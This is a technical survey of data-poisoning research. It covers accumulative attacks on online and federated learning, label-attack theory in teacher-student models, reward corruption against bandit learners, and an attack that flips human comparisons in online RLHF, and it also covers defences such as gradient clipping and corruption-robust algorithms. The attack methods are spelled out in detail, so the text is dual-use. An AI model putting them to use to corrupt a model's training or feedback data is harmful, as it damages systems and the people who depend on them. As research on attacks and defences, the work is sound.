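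The preparation changes the model until v·u is strongly negative for the trigger batch. Fitting that batch then makes the model worse on everything else. In a model with two parameters, for example, v might be (1, 0) and u might be (0.5, 0.5) before the preparation. With η = 0.1, the update lowers the validation loss by 0.05. If the preparation changes v to (1, −3) and u to (0.5, 2), the product is −5.5 and an update with the same η raises the loss by 0.55. The trigger batch can be clean, because the damage comes from the state of the model.

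The attacker combines two directions in parameter space to choose each preparatory batch. The first is the update that the honest batch would have produced, which keeps accuracy up. The second lowers v·u for the trigger batch. The attacker then alters the preparatory batch so that its gradient points as far as possible along the combined direction. In the image experiments, Pang and colleagues stopped the preparation if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%.

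The attacker can choose each preparatory batch as it arrives, but has to know the trigger batch from the start because v·u depends on it. An attacker who supplies the trigger batch can fix it in advance. Using another person's honest batch as the trigger would require knowing part of the future stream.

This attack takes effect during training, whereas a backdoor takes effect when someone uses the finished model. Margiotta and colleagues also distinguish it from attacks like those of Zhang and colleagues, which aim to control the model over a long period, because it aims for immediate disruption.

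### How much damage the trigger did

Pang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. After 40 passes through the data, it classified 83.4% of test images correctly. They then simulated two ways of learning from a stream of data.

In the online-learning simulation, the attacker made barely visible changes to the images. Altering only the trigger batch lowered accuracy by at most 2.9 percentage points. When the attacker prepared the model first and kept refining the trigger during the preparation, accuracy fell 11 points in one update, from 81.2% to 70.1%. After preparation, an unaltered trigger batch lowered accuracy by 4 points. Pang and colleagues increased some of these drops by changing the optimiser's momentum, a setting that controls how much earlier updates carry over into the next one and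 that an attacker who supplies only data could not change.

The attack weakened when the attacker controlled less of each batch. With a refined trigger, the drop was 12.0 points when the attacker could alter every example and 6.2 points when it could alter 10% of them. The poison share also depends on whether it is calculated per batch or over all of training. An attacker who alters every example during two passes, after 40 honest ones, has altered only 4.8% of all the examples used in training.

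The larger and better-known drop in accuracy, from 82.1% to 27.7%, comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send model updates to a server that adds them together. The attacker altered these updates, which gives far more direct control than altering images. The preparation took 1,000 steps, and the trigger batch was honest. Pang and colleagues also tested shorter preparations with one setting of the attack. After an honest trigger, accuracy was 84% with 50 steps of preparation, 63% with 200 and 42% with 500. A poisoned trigger after 200 steps reduced accuracy to 34%.

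### Gradient clipping as a defence

Gradient clipping shortens any update that exceeds a set length. It limits a single harmful update directly, but a prepared model needs only a short push. In the federated simulation, Pang and colleagues compared one poisoned update with an honest trigger after preparation. These are the accuracies afterwards, at one strength setting for each attack:

| Maximum length of the combined update | One poisoned update | Preparation, then an honest batch |
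|---|---|---|
| No limit | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without a limit, an attacker does not need preparation, since a stronger single update reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. With a limit of 10, none of the single updates that Pang and colleagues tried reduced accuracy below 70%, while the prepared attack remained very effective. The tightest limit blocked most of the damage at this setting, although stronger preparation still reduced accuracy to 76.6%. Very tight clipping also slows learning from honest data.

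If the server clips only the sum of all updates to the limit, one malicious device among 100 can be enough for an attack, because it can send an update that cancels the others and adds whatever the attacker wants. If the server clips each device's update before adding them, an attacker's total influence grows with the number of devices they control.

Clipping did better in a later repetition of the image attack. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell at the trigger by 25.3 points without a defense and by 4.6 points with clipping. Clipping did not lower accuracy on clean data in their tests. The attack was less stealthy than intended because preparation alone reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 86.3% to 75.7%, which an operator watching accuracy could have noticed.

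Zhu and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares the current model's output on each example with that of an older copy. An attacker tunes poisoned examples to the current model, so the two outputs tend to differ more on them than on clean examples. The defence corrects examples with a large difference, and it reduced the drop at the trigger to 3.8 points. An attacker can try to keep the difference small, but this weakens the attack. As Zhu and colleagues limited the difference more tightly, the drop in an undefended model fell from 30.0 points to 5.4.

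### What the attacker must know and control

Zhang and colleagues and Pang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can read the model's parameters at every step. This is realistic in federated learning, where the server sends the model to the participating devices, but the users of a spam filter normally see only its decisions. Bose and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough side knowledge may be able to infer hidden parameters from a model's answers, but the experiments of 2019 and 2021 did not include that step. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) presents an attack on continual learning that works without access to the trained model.

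The other strong assumption is that the attacker controls the data. In the main experiments, the attacker could alter every example in the stream, or the combined update in the federated case, which an ordinary user cannot do. The tests with smaller shares of poisoned data are closer to what an ordinary user could do, but they still used altered images rather than false labels or ratings. The models were also small by current standards, so the measured drops provide little evidence of how much damage the same methods would do to a large language model.

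## 2023: How strong an attack on labels must be

The attackers in the 2019 and 2021 experiments mostly altered inputs, but an outsider who supplies ratings or spam reports can change only labels. Margiotta and colleagues studied this case in 2023. Their attacker pursues an objective that accumulates over an endless data stream, so they examined where the learner settles under a permanent attack. For a linear learner, they found formulas that relate where it settles to the batch size, the share of samples that are poisoned, and how heavily the attacker's objective penalizes manipulation.

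### Teacher, student and attacker

Physicists who study learning often use two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher is fixed and produces the true labels, and the student learns from them one batch at a time. Because researchers know the teacher's parameters, they can measure exactly how far the student is from the teacher. Margiotta and colleagues added an attacker, who wants the student to copy a third model, the target.

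The attacker sees each batch of P inputs and chooses a number a. For every input in the batch, the student then receives the label

y = (1 − a) · (teacher's label) + a · (target's label)

When a = 0, the labels are the teacher's. When a = 1, they are the target's, and values above 1 move them past the target's, even further from the teacher's. The student takes one gradient step on the squared error per batch. Its position d is 0 when it matches the teacher and 1 when it matches the target. The attack begins after the student has learned the teacher's answers, so d starts at 0.

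At each step the attacker incurs a penalty for the student's remaining distance from the target and another for changing the labels. The second penalty is proportional to C·a², where C is the cost of action. At C = 1, replacing every label with the target's incurs the same penalty as leaving the student in agreement with the teacher. C therefore reflects the attacker's priorities and circumstances, and an operator cannot determine it by examining the learner.

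### Where the student settles

In very large batches, random differences between examples average out, and the linear student behaves like the one-dimensional learner in the worked example of 2018. Once it has settled, d = a, and the attacker pays

(1 − a)² + C a²

per step. Raising a slightly reduces the first term at the rate 2(1 − a) and increases the second at the rate 2Ca. The two rates are equal at

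d = a = 1/(C + 1)

The worked example had C = 1, which gives 0.5. If the penalty on manipulation is smaller, with C = 0.25, the student settles at 0.8, and with C = 4 it settles at 0.2. The student reaches the target only if there is no penalty, and manipulation still has some effect however large C is.

This lasting effect arises because the squared penalty is almost zero for very small lies. An attacker who flips two-valued reports instead incurs a penalty for each flip. Suppose, for illustration, that the attacker flips a fraction a of all reports and the penalty is C·a. The best value of a is then 1 − C/2, which reaches zero at C = 2, and no attack is worthwhile when C is larger. At C = 1, the student is still exactly halfway.

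### Smooth parameters, sudden errors

Suppose the sign of the student's output decides the class, and the target is the exact opposite of the teacher, with every weight reversed. At position d the student's weights are then 1 − 2d times the teacher's:

| Cost of action C | Position d | Student's weights, as a multiple of the teacher's | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |
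| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0% |

As C falls, the weights shrink smoothly, pass through zero at C = 1 and grow again with the opposite sign. The class depends only on the sign, so accuracy drops suddenly from 100% to 0% there. Margiotta and colleagues proved that this sudden drop occurs in the limit of infinitely large batches. With smaller batches, the student's weights fluctuate around their average, so accuracy falls steeply but not all at once.

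An operator who monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong at C = 1.1, even though the student's outputs would have shrunk to a twentieth of their proper size. Monitoring output size would reveal the attack much earlier.

With an opposite target, each poisoned label equals 1 − 2a times the true one. The student's accuracy collapses at a = 0.5 because every label has the wrong sign above that value.

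The jump also requires a target exactly opposite to the teacher. If the target's weights have the same overall size as the teacher's but are at right angles to them, accuracy changes only from 76.5% at C = 1.1 to 73.3% at C = 0.9. These figures come from the same formula for d and assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with no preferred direction. In this model, an attacker therefore faces no threshold unless the target is the exact reverse of the teacher.

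Parameters also move smoothly in many other cases. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, consider a model trained on a fixed mixture of data, a fraction ε of which is poisoned. They prove that if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum on clean data, a small ε shifts the parameters in proportion to ε. The loss on clean data then generally rises in proportion to ε², because the loss is flat at its minimum.

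In experiments by Halder and colleagues, language models did not follow this rule. The researchers trained models on partly corrupted text and measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model predicts text less well. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a non-integer power of ε, which the smooth theory cannot produce. They suggest rare examples with unusually large influence may be the cause. In a regression model they built to show this effect, the damage in one regime grows as ε raised to a power below 1, so small poison shares do far more harm than the smooth theory predicts. The language-model experiments used untargeted corruption during initial training, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who chooses each label.

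### Why small batches help the attacker

For batches of limited size, Margiotta and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the student's average position is

d = 1 / ( (P/(P + 2)) · C + 1 )

With C = 1, this gives 0.50 for very large batches, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.75 for single examples.

The reason lies in how much examples differ. Let r be the difference between the teacher's and the target's labels on one example, scaled so that r² averages 1. Where r is close to zero, the two models agree, and an attacker who mixes their labels changes almost nothing. Where r is large, the same a moves the student a long way. For a single example the greedy attacker therefore chooses, on average,

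a = r² (1 − d)/C

The push towards the target is a·r², which is proportional to r⁴. For a normal distribution, r⁴ averages 3, so the average push is 3(1 − d)/C. The honest part of the labels pulls the student back with average strength d. Setting the two equal gives d = 1/(C/3 + 1), which is the formula above with P = 1.

In a larger batch, the attacker has to use the same a for every example. Both the choice of a and its effect then depend on the batch average of r². The square of that average has a mean of 1 + 2/P, which falls from 3 for a single example towards 1 as the batch grows. The factor P/(P + 2) comes from the reciprocal of this mean.

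Small batches let the attacker concentrate manipulation on the examples where it works best. With C = 1 and single examples, the average a is 0.25, compared with 0.5 in large batches, yet the student ends up further from the truth. The size of this advantage depends on the data, and it would disappear if the teacher and the target disagreed by the same amount on every example.

An attacker can get the same advantage in large batches by choosing a separate a for each example. Margiotta and colleagues found that the student then settles at

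d = 1/(C/3 + 1)

whatever the batch size. This version is closer to feedback poisoning, because people who submit ratings decide on them one at a time. An operator who moves to larger batches therefore gains protection only against attackers who cannot adjust individual labels.

### When the attacker controls only part of the feedback

If the attacker can alter only a share ρ of each batch, and applies the same a to all the examples in that share, the formula becomes

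d = 1 / ( (P/(ρP + 2)) · C + 1 )

For large batches this is close to 1/(C/ρ + 1), so the cost of action effectively rises from C to C/ρ. An attacker with a tenth of the feedback does as well as one with all of it whose manipulation costs ten times as much. The formulas give these positions for C = 1:

| Batch size | All labels altered together | Half of them | A tenth of them | All labels altered separately |
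|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.75 |

The formula assumes that the attacker chooses a without compensating for the clean examples. In large batches, this is the right choice if each altered label carries a separate penalty. The attacker then minimizes a total penalty of (1 − ρa)² + ρCa² per step, which gives the same position as the formula.

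The threshold also depends on ρ. With an opposite target, the average student reaches the halfway point at C = ρ + 2/P, which is close to ρ for large batches. An attacker who controls a tenth of the feedback can thus still reverse the student's answers if the penalty on manipulation is low enough, but only with extreme labels. At ρ = 0.1, the halfway point requires a = 5, so if the true label is +1 and the target's is −1, the attacker has to send −9.

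Most feedback systems would reject such a label. A star rating has a highest and a lowest value, and a spam report has only two possible values. If a cannot exceed 1, an attacker who controls a random share ρ of the examples can move the linear student no further than d = ρ on average. To reverse the student's answers, the attacker must then control more than half of the feedback, however easy manipulation is. The formula with C/ρ doesn't include this limit on the labels.

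This protection weakens if the attacker can choose which examples to falsify. In another original illustration, the labels are +1 or −1, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and the linear student minimises the squared error. Flipping labels at random reduces the student's weights to zero only when half of the labels are false. An attacker who can inspect every example and flip the labels of those furthest from the boundary between the classes needs to flip only about 24%. An attacker with access to a random 60% of the examples must flip about 33% of all labels in the stream, and one with access to a random half must flip every label in that half.

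Experiments with a strict limit on flips support the same conclusion. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who can access a fraction k of the examples in each round and flip the labels of a fraction b of those. For each accessible example, the attacker calculates how far a false label would turn the model's next update away from the honest direction, then flips the labels with the largest effect. For linear classifiers whose updates average over the batch, they proved that no other choice of flips within these limits turns that round's update further from the honest direction.

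In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, these selected flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. When El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi held the product kb constant, a larger k (broader access) often did more damage than a larger b (more flips), because a larger pool contains more examples on which a false label does unusual harm. The share of poisoned labels alone therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among many examples.

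### Why greedy attacks worked this time

Greedy attacks achieved little in the 2019 experiments but nearly matched clairvoyant attacks in Margiotta and colleagues' experiments, because the two groups differed in how much importance they gave to the model after the next update.

The one-dimensional learner shows the difference. The following check is an illustration and not taken from either paper. A greedy attacker chooses a to minimise

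C a² + w (1 − d′)², where d′ = (1 − h) d + h a

Here d′ is the position after the next update, h is the learning rate and w is the weight on that position. Setting the derivative to zero gives C a = w h (1 − d′), and at rest, where d′ = d = a, this becomes

d = w h / (C + w h)

With C = 1 and h = 0.02, the results are:

| Weight on the next position | Where the learner settles | Attacker's cost per step |
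|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

With a weight of 1, the attacker counts only the first step of a lasting effect. Each later update leaves 98% of the effect, so the total over all steps is 1/h = 50 times the effect at the first step. With a weight of 50, the attacker counts this whole benefit in advance and no longer needs to plan for it. With a larger weight, the attacker overestimates the benefit and pushes too hard.

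In the linear model of Margiotta and colleagues, the weight is D/η, where D is the number of input features and η is the learning rate. They interpret this as the time over which the student's earlier weights lose their influence on its current ones. Their experiments used D = 10 and η = 0.2, so the weight was 50, as in the illustration. The greedy attacker of 2019 counted the next model roughly once. In the table, that choice achieves about 8% of the possible saving, similar to the greedy attack's 11% in the 2019 clustering test.

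Even with the right weight, a greedy attack differs from a planned one. In the illustration, the greedy attacker with a weight of 50 begins with a = 0.98, whereas the best plan begins with 0.70. Both reach the same resting level, and the greedy attacker's total cost is only about 1.0 higher, or about twice the resting cost per step. Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran both attacks on the same stream. Greedy actions were usually larger than clairvoyant ones, except where the clairvoyant attacker made a very large change to benefit from it later. The student followed almost the same path under both attacks.

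They also compared four strategies after the student had settled, using single-example batches and C = 1. The attacker's cost was highest with a constant a, followed by reinforcement learning, the greedy attack and the clairvoyant attack, with only a small gap between the last two. The reinforcement-learning attacker did not know the learning rule, a case Zhu had proposed in 2018, and it needed longer streams and more computation to find a policy. The greedy attacker knows the rule and simulates a range of values for a before each update.

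These comparisons favour the greedy attack in one respect. Margiotta and colleagues ran streams of 100,000 batches and averaged the cost over only the last 1,000 steps, which excluded the early phase, where planning matters more. The 2019 streams were far shorter, and discounting gave more weight to the early steps.

The comparison with the clairvoyant attack also covers only a linear learner and a perceptron, which is a linear learner with a curved output function. The clairvoyant attack was too difficult to compute for a two-layer network, so the tests don't show how close the greedy attack came to the best possible attack on that network.

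A larger weight also cannot help where the best route is indirect, as in the teaching problem of Lessard and colleagues. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* notes the same limitation for training schedules. A schedule that reduces the error as much as possible at each step can do much better than a constant one but does not always give the best final model.

The attacker in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's study has a fixed limit on flips per round and cannot save unused flips for later. It gains nothing by holding back, so it uses the most harmful flips available in each round. The researchers acknowledge that this rule replaces the real long-term goal, damaging the final model, with a one-step substitute. Timing would matter if the attacker instead had a single limit for the whole stream.

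### Tests on image classifiers

The formulas describe linear learners with normally distributed inputs, so Margiotta and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in other settings. On artificial data, the perceptron and a network with 100 hidden units settled near the positions the linear formula predicts.

They then used two tasks with real images, telling handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. For each task, they trained a teacher network and used its outputs as the true labels for a student of the same design. The attacker stayed inactive at first to find a suitable weight for the next step, then began a greedy attack in which a could range from 0 to 1. They rotated each image slightly at random, so the student never saw exactly the same example twice.

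For the digits, the students were a logistic regression on ten summary features and LeNet, an early image-recognition network. All their parameters were updated during the attack. For the cats and dogs, the students were VGG11 and ResNet18, larger networks already trained on the ImageNet collection. Only their last layer was updated, as is often done when developers adapt a large network to a new task.

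All four students behaved much like the linear one. They moved further from the teacher as C fell, smaller batches made the attack more effective, and accuracy collapsed when C dropped below a critical value. The attack affected some students more than others, and Margiotta and colleagues left open whether more complex models are more or less vulnerable. The results for LeNet come from a single run, because finding the right weight for the next step takes a long time when every layer is being trained.

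VGG11 and ResNet18 also had weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero at every step. As a result, the student stayed some distance from the teacher even when the penalty on manipulation was so high that the attacker did almost nothing. The student also stopped short of the target when the penalty was close to zero.

A small extension of the linear model, again an illustration, explains both effects. If weight decay is λ times as strong as the pull of the labels, and the target is the opposite of the teacher, the student settles at

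d = (λ + 2a) / (2(1 + λ))

With λ = 0.25, the student settles at 0.1 under honest labels and at 0.9 when every label is the target's. Zero lies halfway between the teacher and its opposite, so the penalty draws the student towards the middle from either side. The student's answers still reverse at a = 0.5, so the penalty doesn't change how false the labels must be. But each change in the labels now moves the student less, so the cost of manipulation must be lower before the attacker benefits from going that far. The critical cost falls from 1 to 1/(1 + λ), or 0.8 here. This protection is modest, and it makes the student fit honest labels less accurately.

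### Deadlines, correlated data and defences

The formulas for d apply once the student has had time to settle. Margiotta and colleagues note that real attackers may have limited time, and that the attack slows the learning of complex models. In the one-dimensional learner with h = 0.02 and an opposite target, any a above 0.5 eventually reverses the answers, but this takes 195 updates with a = 0.51, 89 with a = 0.6 and 35 with a = 1. An attacker with a deadline must therefore set labels well beyond the threshold or start early.

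Margiotta and colleagues say that their approach could be adapted to a fixed end date, but they did not do this. In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024) solved a related problem in which the training is meant to help the student. The student has learned one task and has a fixed period to learn a second without forgetting the first. The trainer chooses which task to present at each moment, aiming only to minimise errors at the end. In the best schedules, the student first practises only the new task and then returns to the old one, which worked better than alternating between the two. This showed that the mathematics can handle a deadline, but neither group calculated the best label attack with a fixed end date in a teacher-student model.

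The 2023 analysis also assumes that examples arrive independently from an unchanging source. Real feedback often comes in runs, as when a news event produces many similar messages, and its topics change over time. The best weight for a greedy attack depends on how long the attack's effect on the model lasts, which may vary if the examples that would correct it stop arriving for a while. Margiotta and colleagues leave both correlated and shifting data to future work.

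Their learner also has no defence and accepts every label, although an operator could compare labels from different sources or discard those that disagree sharply with the current model. An attacker who has to get past such checks may do much less damage than the formulas suggest. Bose and colleagues later derived bounds on adaptive attacks in which the attacker can send only data from a permitted set, which can represent the data that an outlier detector accepts.

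Simple protection of this sort has limits against label flips. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested a small neural network whose updates used either the median of the submitted values or an average that left out the highest and lowest 10%. The flips they selected still reduced accuracy under both rules, because a real image with a wrong but permitted label produces an update that does not look unusual.

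## 2018 to 2026: False rewards and preferences given to learners that choose what to try

The attacks described so far assume that incoming data do not depend on what the model has learned. In many systems, however, what the model has learned affects which data it receives next. A news site, for example, finds out how readers respond only to the articles it shows them. The simplest mathematical model of such a system is the bandit, in which a learner chooses one of K options in each round and sees the reward for that option only.

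The learner has to balance exploiting the option that looks best against exploring the others, which may be better than they look. Two common rules do this in different ways:

- An epsilon-greedy learner usually chooses the option with the highest average reward so far. With a small probability ε(t), which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/t, it chooses at random.
- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner adds a bonus to each option's average and chooses the highest total. One version uses the bonus 3σ√(ln t / N), where σ is the noise in the rewards and N is the number of times the learner has tried the option.

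In the one-parameter spam filter, honest reports keep arriving after a false one and gradually erase its effect. But a bandit learner that receives a false low reward for an option tries that option less often, so it collects fewer of the honest rewards that would correct the error.

### Making the other options look worse

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an attacker who sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker doesn't know the options' true average rewards. The attacker's running objective is to make the learner choose an inferior target option in almost every round.

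Jun and colleagues' attacker changes rewards only when the learner tries an option other than the target, subtracting just enough to push that option's average below the target's by a safety margin. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone because raising them would require changes in almost every round, since the learner would keep choosing the target.

The target then always looks best to an epsilon-greedy learner, so the learner tries other options only when it explores. If the exploration probability ε(t) is proportional to 1/t, the expected number of exploration rounds grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is roughly log T after T rounds. Each time the learner tries another option, the attacker must change the reward by, on average, little more than that option's true advantage over the target, written Δ. The total change therefore grows in proportion to log T, plus a smaller term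 for noise.

In a simulation with two options, the attack made an epsilon-greedy learner choose the inferior one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without an attack. Under attack, a UCB learner chose the inferior option in all but 2 of 10 million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without an attack.

Against the UCB learner, the attacker can also choose an extra margin Δ₀ by which the other options must fall short of the target. The learner then tries each of them at most about 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T times, so a larger margin means fewer tries. In the simulations, the attacker changed the rewards heavily near the start and very little afterwards. An attacker who knows T in advance can choose a margin for which the total change to the rewards grows only as √(log T).

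*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives another attack on UCB and the first lower bound on how much such an attack must change the rewards in total. The attack's total change matches this bound up to factors of log log T. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised learners such as epsilon-greedy.

### A worked example with two options

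The following calculations are original illustrations. Option A always pays 0.8 and option B always pays 0.5, and the attacker wants the learner to choose B. An epsilon-greedy learner tries each option once and then explores with probability 1/t. The attacker can either lower every reward from A to 0.45 or raise every reward from B to 0.85:

| Rounds | Expected tries of A | Total change, lowering A | Total change, raising B |
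|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 3,498 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 350,000 |

Running the system a hundred times longer adds only about 0.8 to the cost of the first attack.

For a UCB learner with σ = 0.1, the cost depends on how low the attacker holds A's average:

| A's average under attack | Tries of A in a million rounds | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 476 | 167 |
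| 0 | 5 | 4.0 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.6 |

Large false rewards require less total manipulation because they keep the learner away from A for longer. If the attacker reports −0.5 for the first try of A and then stops, the learner does not try A again until about round 73,000. By then it has lost almost 22,000 in reward. After that, four true rewards are enough to restore A to first place.

If the system accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower a single reward no further than 0, and the learner returns to A in round 47. Jun and colleagues do not limit how far the attacker can lower a reward, and they note that bounded or discrete rewards need a new analysis. Their simulations therefore overstate the effect of a few false star ratings.

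Timing matters in this example even though the learner uses plain averages, which do not depend on the order of the rewards. Suppose the learner has already received 10,000 honest rewards from A. An attacker limited to values between 0 and 1 must send more than 6,000 zeros to bring A's average below 0.5. An attacker who starts in the first round needs to falsify only about five rewards in 10,000 rounds, because the epsilon-greedy learner rarely tries A again.

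### Learners that tolerate false rewards

Researchers measure a bandit learner's performance by its regret, the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. In the example, each choice of B adds 0.3 to the regret. When rewards are unaltered, good algorithms keep regret to roughly log T times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options, where Δ is now how far an option's average reward falls below the best option's. Under Jun and colleagues' attack, regret grows in proportion to T, although the total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows only with log T.

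Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked how regret must grow with the total corruption C, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward. They start with a learner that tries all the options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. An attacker can make this learner drop the best option by falsifying roughly the first log T rounds.

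If the learner knows the total corruption C, it can add C/n to its margin of error for an option it has tried n times. This protects the best option, because the corruption cannot shift an option's average by more than C/n. But the learner then takes longer to drop bad options, even when nobody attacks.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid much of this loss by running several copies of the learner side by side, using some often and others rarely. A copy that chooses in only one round out of C receives, on average, a total corruption of at most 1. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it drops an option, the faster copies must drop it too. The method works even if C isn't known in advance. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is at most proportional to KC times the sum of 1/Δ, plus the regret expected without an attack.

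In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) reduced the part of the regret due to corruption to KC, the number of options times the total corruption. Their algorithm, BARBAR, never drops an option permanently. It works in periods that grow roughly fourfold in length, and if an option looks worse in one period, BARBAR tries it less often in the next. It plans each period using only the rewards from the one before, so false rewards early on cannot distort the averages forever. With ten options and a million rounds, the regret on a standard hard problem is about 3,200 without an attack. Corruption of about 316 would add a similar amount, ignoring constants and logarithms.

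In BARBAR, the length of each period depends on the rewards in the one before. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, explain that an attacker can therefore use the whole budget in one period to make the next much longer, so the learner tries bad options more times. Hu and Chen fix the lengths in advance and give the spare rounds to the option that looked best. This removes the factor K, so corruption adds regret proportional to C. Another family of algorithms had already achieved this, but those algorithms must solve an optimisation problem in every round.

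No algorithm can make regret fully independent of the attacker's total corruption, C. Lykouris and colleagues give an example in which one option's reward is 1 higher than the other's, but the attacker makes the two look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average. The best robust algorithms therefore keep the damage roughly proportional to C. Against them, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, only if C grows nearly as fast.

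### Attackers who see each choice first

These guarantees do not directly cover Jun and colleagues' attack because they assume a different kind of attacker. Lykouris and Gupta assume a weak attacker, who must set the false rewards for every option before the learner makes its random choice. Jun and colleagues assume a strong attacker, who waits for the choice and needs to change only the reward that the learner receives. In the epsilon-greedy example, a weak attacker would have to lower A's reward in every round in case the learner chose it. Over 10,000 rounds, this gives a corruption of 3,500, compared with a total change of 1.8 for a strong attacker.

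A person who rates a recommendation or an answer has already seen it, so the strong attacker is the more realistic model of false ratings. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain why many algorithms are especially vulnerable to this attacker. These algorithms divide each reward by the probability of choosing that option, to compensate for options they rarely choose. If the probability is 1%, an error of 1 in the reward shifts the estimate by 100. A weak attacker's change reaches the learner only once in 100 rounds on average, so its average effect is still 1. A strong attacker can save the whole budget for the rounds when the learner chooses the rare option.

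Di and Gu study linear bandits, in which d numbers describe each option and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Their algorithm limits the influence of rarely chosen options in a way that doesn't depend on the probabilities of choosing them. Ignoring logarithms, its regret is at most proportional to √(dT log K) + dC, where T is the number of rounds, K is the number of options and C is the total corruption. This holds even if the honest rewards also change unpredictably.

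The second term cannot be much smaller, because Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that a strong attacker can always force regret proportional to dC. With d separate options, the attacker can hide the best one by falsifying its reward the first C times the learner tries it. The learner doesn't know which option is best, so it has to try each one about C times.

The operator of Di and Gu's algorithm must set an upper limit on C in advance. The guarantee no longer applies if this limit is too low, and it is weaker than necessary if the limit is too high.

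### Preferences instead of rewards

In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two options in each round and receives only a preference between them. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring the first option depends on the difference between their hidden rewards. In the Bradley–Terry model, this probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−difference)),

which is 50% for equally good options and 73% when the first is better by 1.

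An attacker can only reverse a preference or leave it alone, so the size of a false preference is fixed. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) considers a strong attacker who sees both the chosen pair and the true preference and can reverse up to C preferences. In earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues, the attacker had to act before the learner chose the pair.

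Di and colleagues' learner gives less weight to comparisons about which its earlier data are uninformative. A false answer would otherwise have the most influence there, because few other answers could contradict it. The resulting regret is at most proportional, up to logarithms, to

d√T/κ + dC/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the probability curve over the range of possible differences. They also prove a lower bound showing that regret must grow with d√T and dC in this way. In their experiments, the algorithm did better than earlier dueling-bandit methods against several types of false feedback.

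The slope measures how much an answer reveals about the difference in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model it is 0.25 for equally good options but about 0.007 when one is better by 5, because people then almost always choose the better one. For differences of up to 5, 1/κ is about 150. Di and colleagues removed κ from the first term for this model, but it remains in the term for false answers.

### An attack on online learning from human preferences

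In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training turns these comparisons into rewards. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed an attack on a learner that asks for comparisons while it trains in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, a separate problem from flipped preferences in a fixed dataset.

Their learner uses an existing method called Preference-to-Reward. When it needs a reward for a sequence of actions, it first checks whether its earlier data determine that reward closely enough. If not, it collects m human comparisons between the sequence and a fixed reference, and converts the share that the sequence wins into an estimated reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these estimates to improve the policy.

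The attacker intercepts the answers and wants the learner to adopt a target policy. As in Jun and colleagues' attack, it leaves feedback about the target unchanged and makes everything else look worse. It alters comparisons for a sequence only if the target policy could not have produced that sequence, replacing the answers with ones that would be typical if the sequence's true reward were zero. The analysis requires the reference either to follow the target policy or to have zero reward.

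Yang and colleagues count the attack's cost as the number of answers changed. With high probability, this is at most proportional to

d_R² / (ε²α²)

ignoring logarithms. Here d_R measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, ε is the allowed error in the learned policy's value, and α is the smallest slope of the probability curve. The cost stays limited because the learner stops asking about sequences once its data determine their rewards.

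The theorem guarantees that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the false rewards. Yang and colleagues state that it must also behave almost like the target, but this does not follow if the target's reward is small. If the target's reward is 0.2 and everything else appears to give 0, a policy that follows the target half the time gets only 0.1 less than the optimum.

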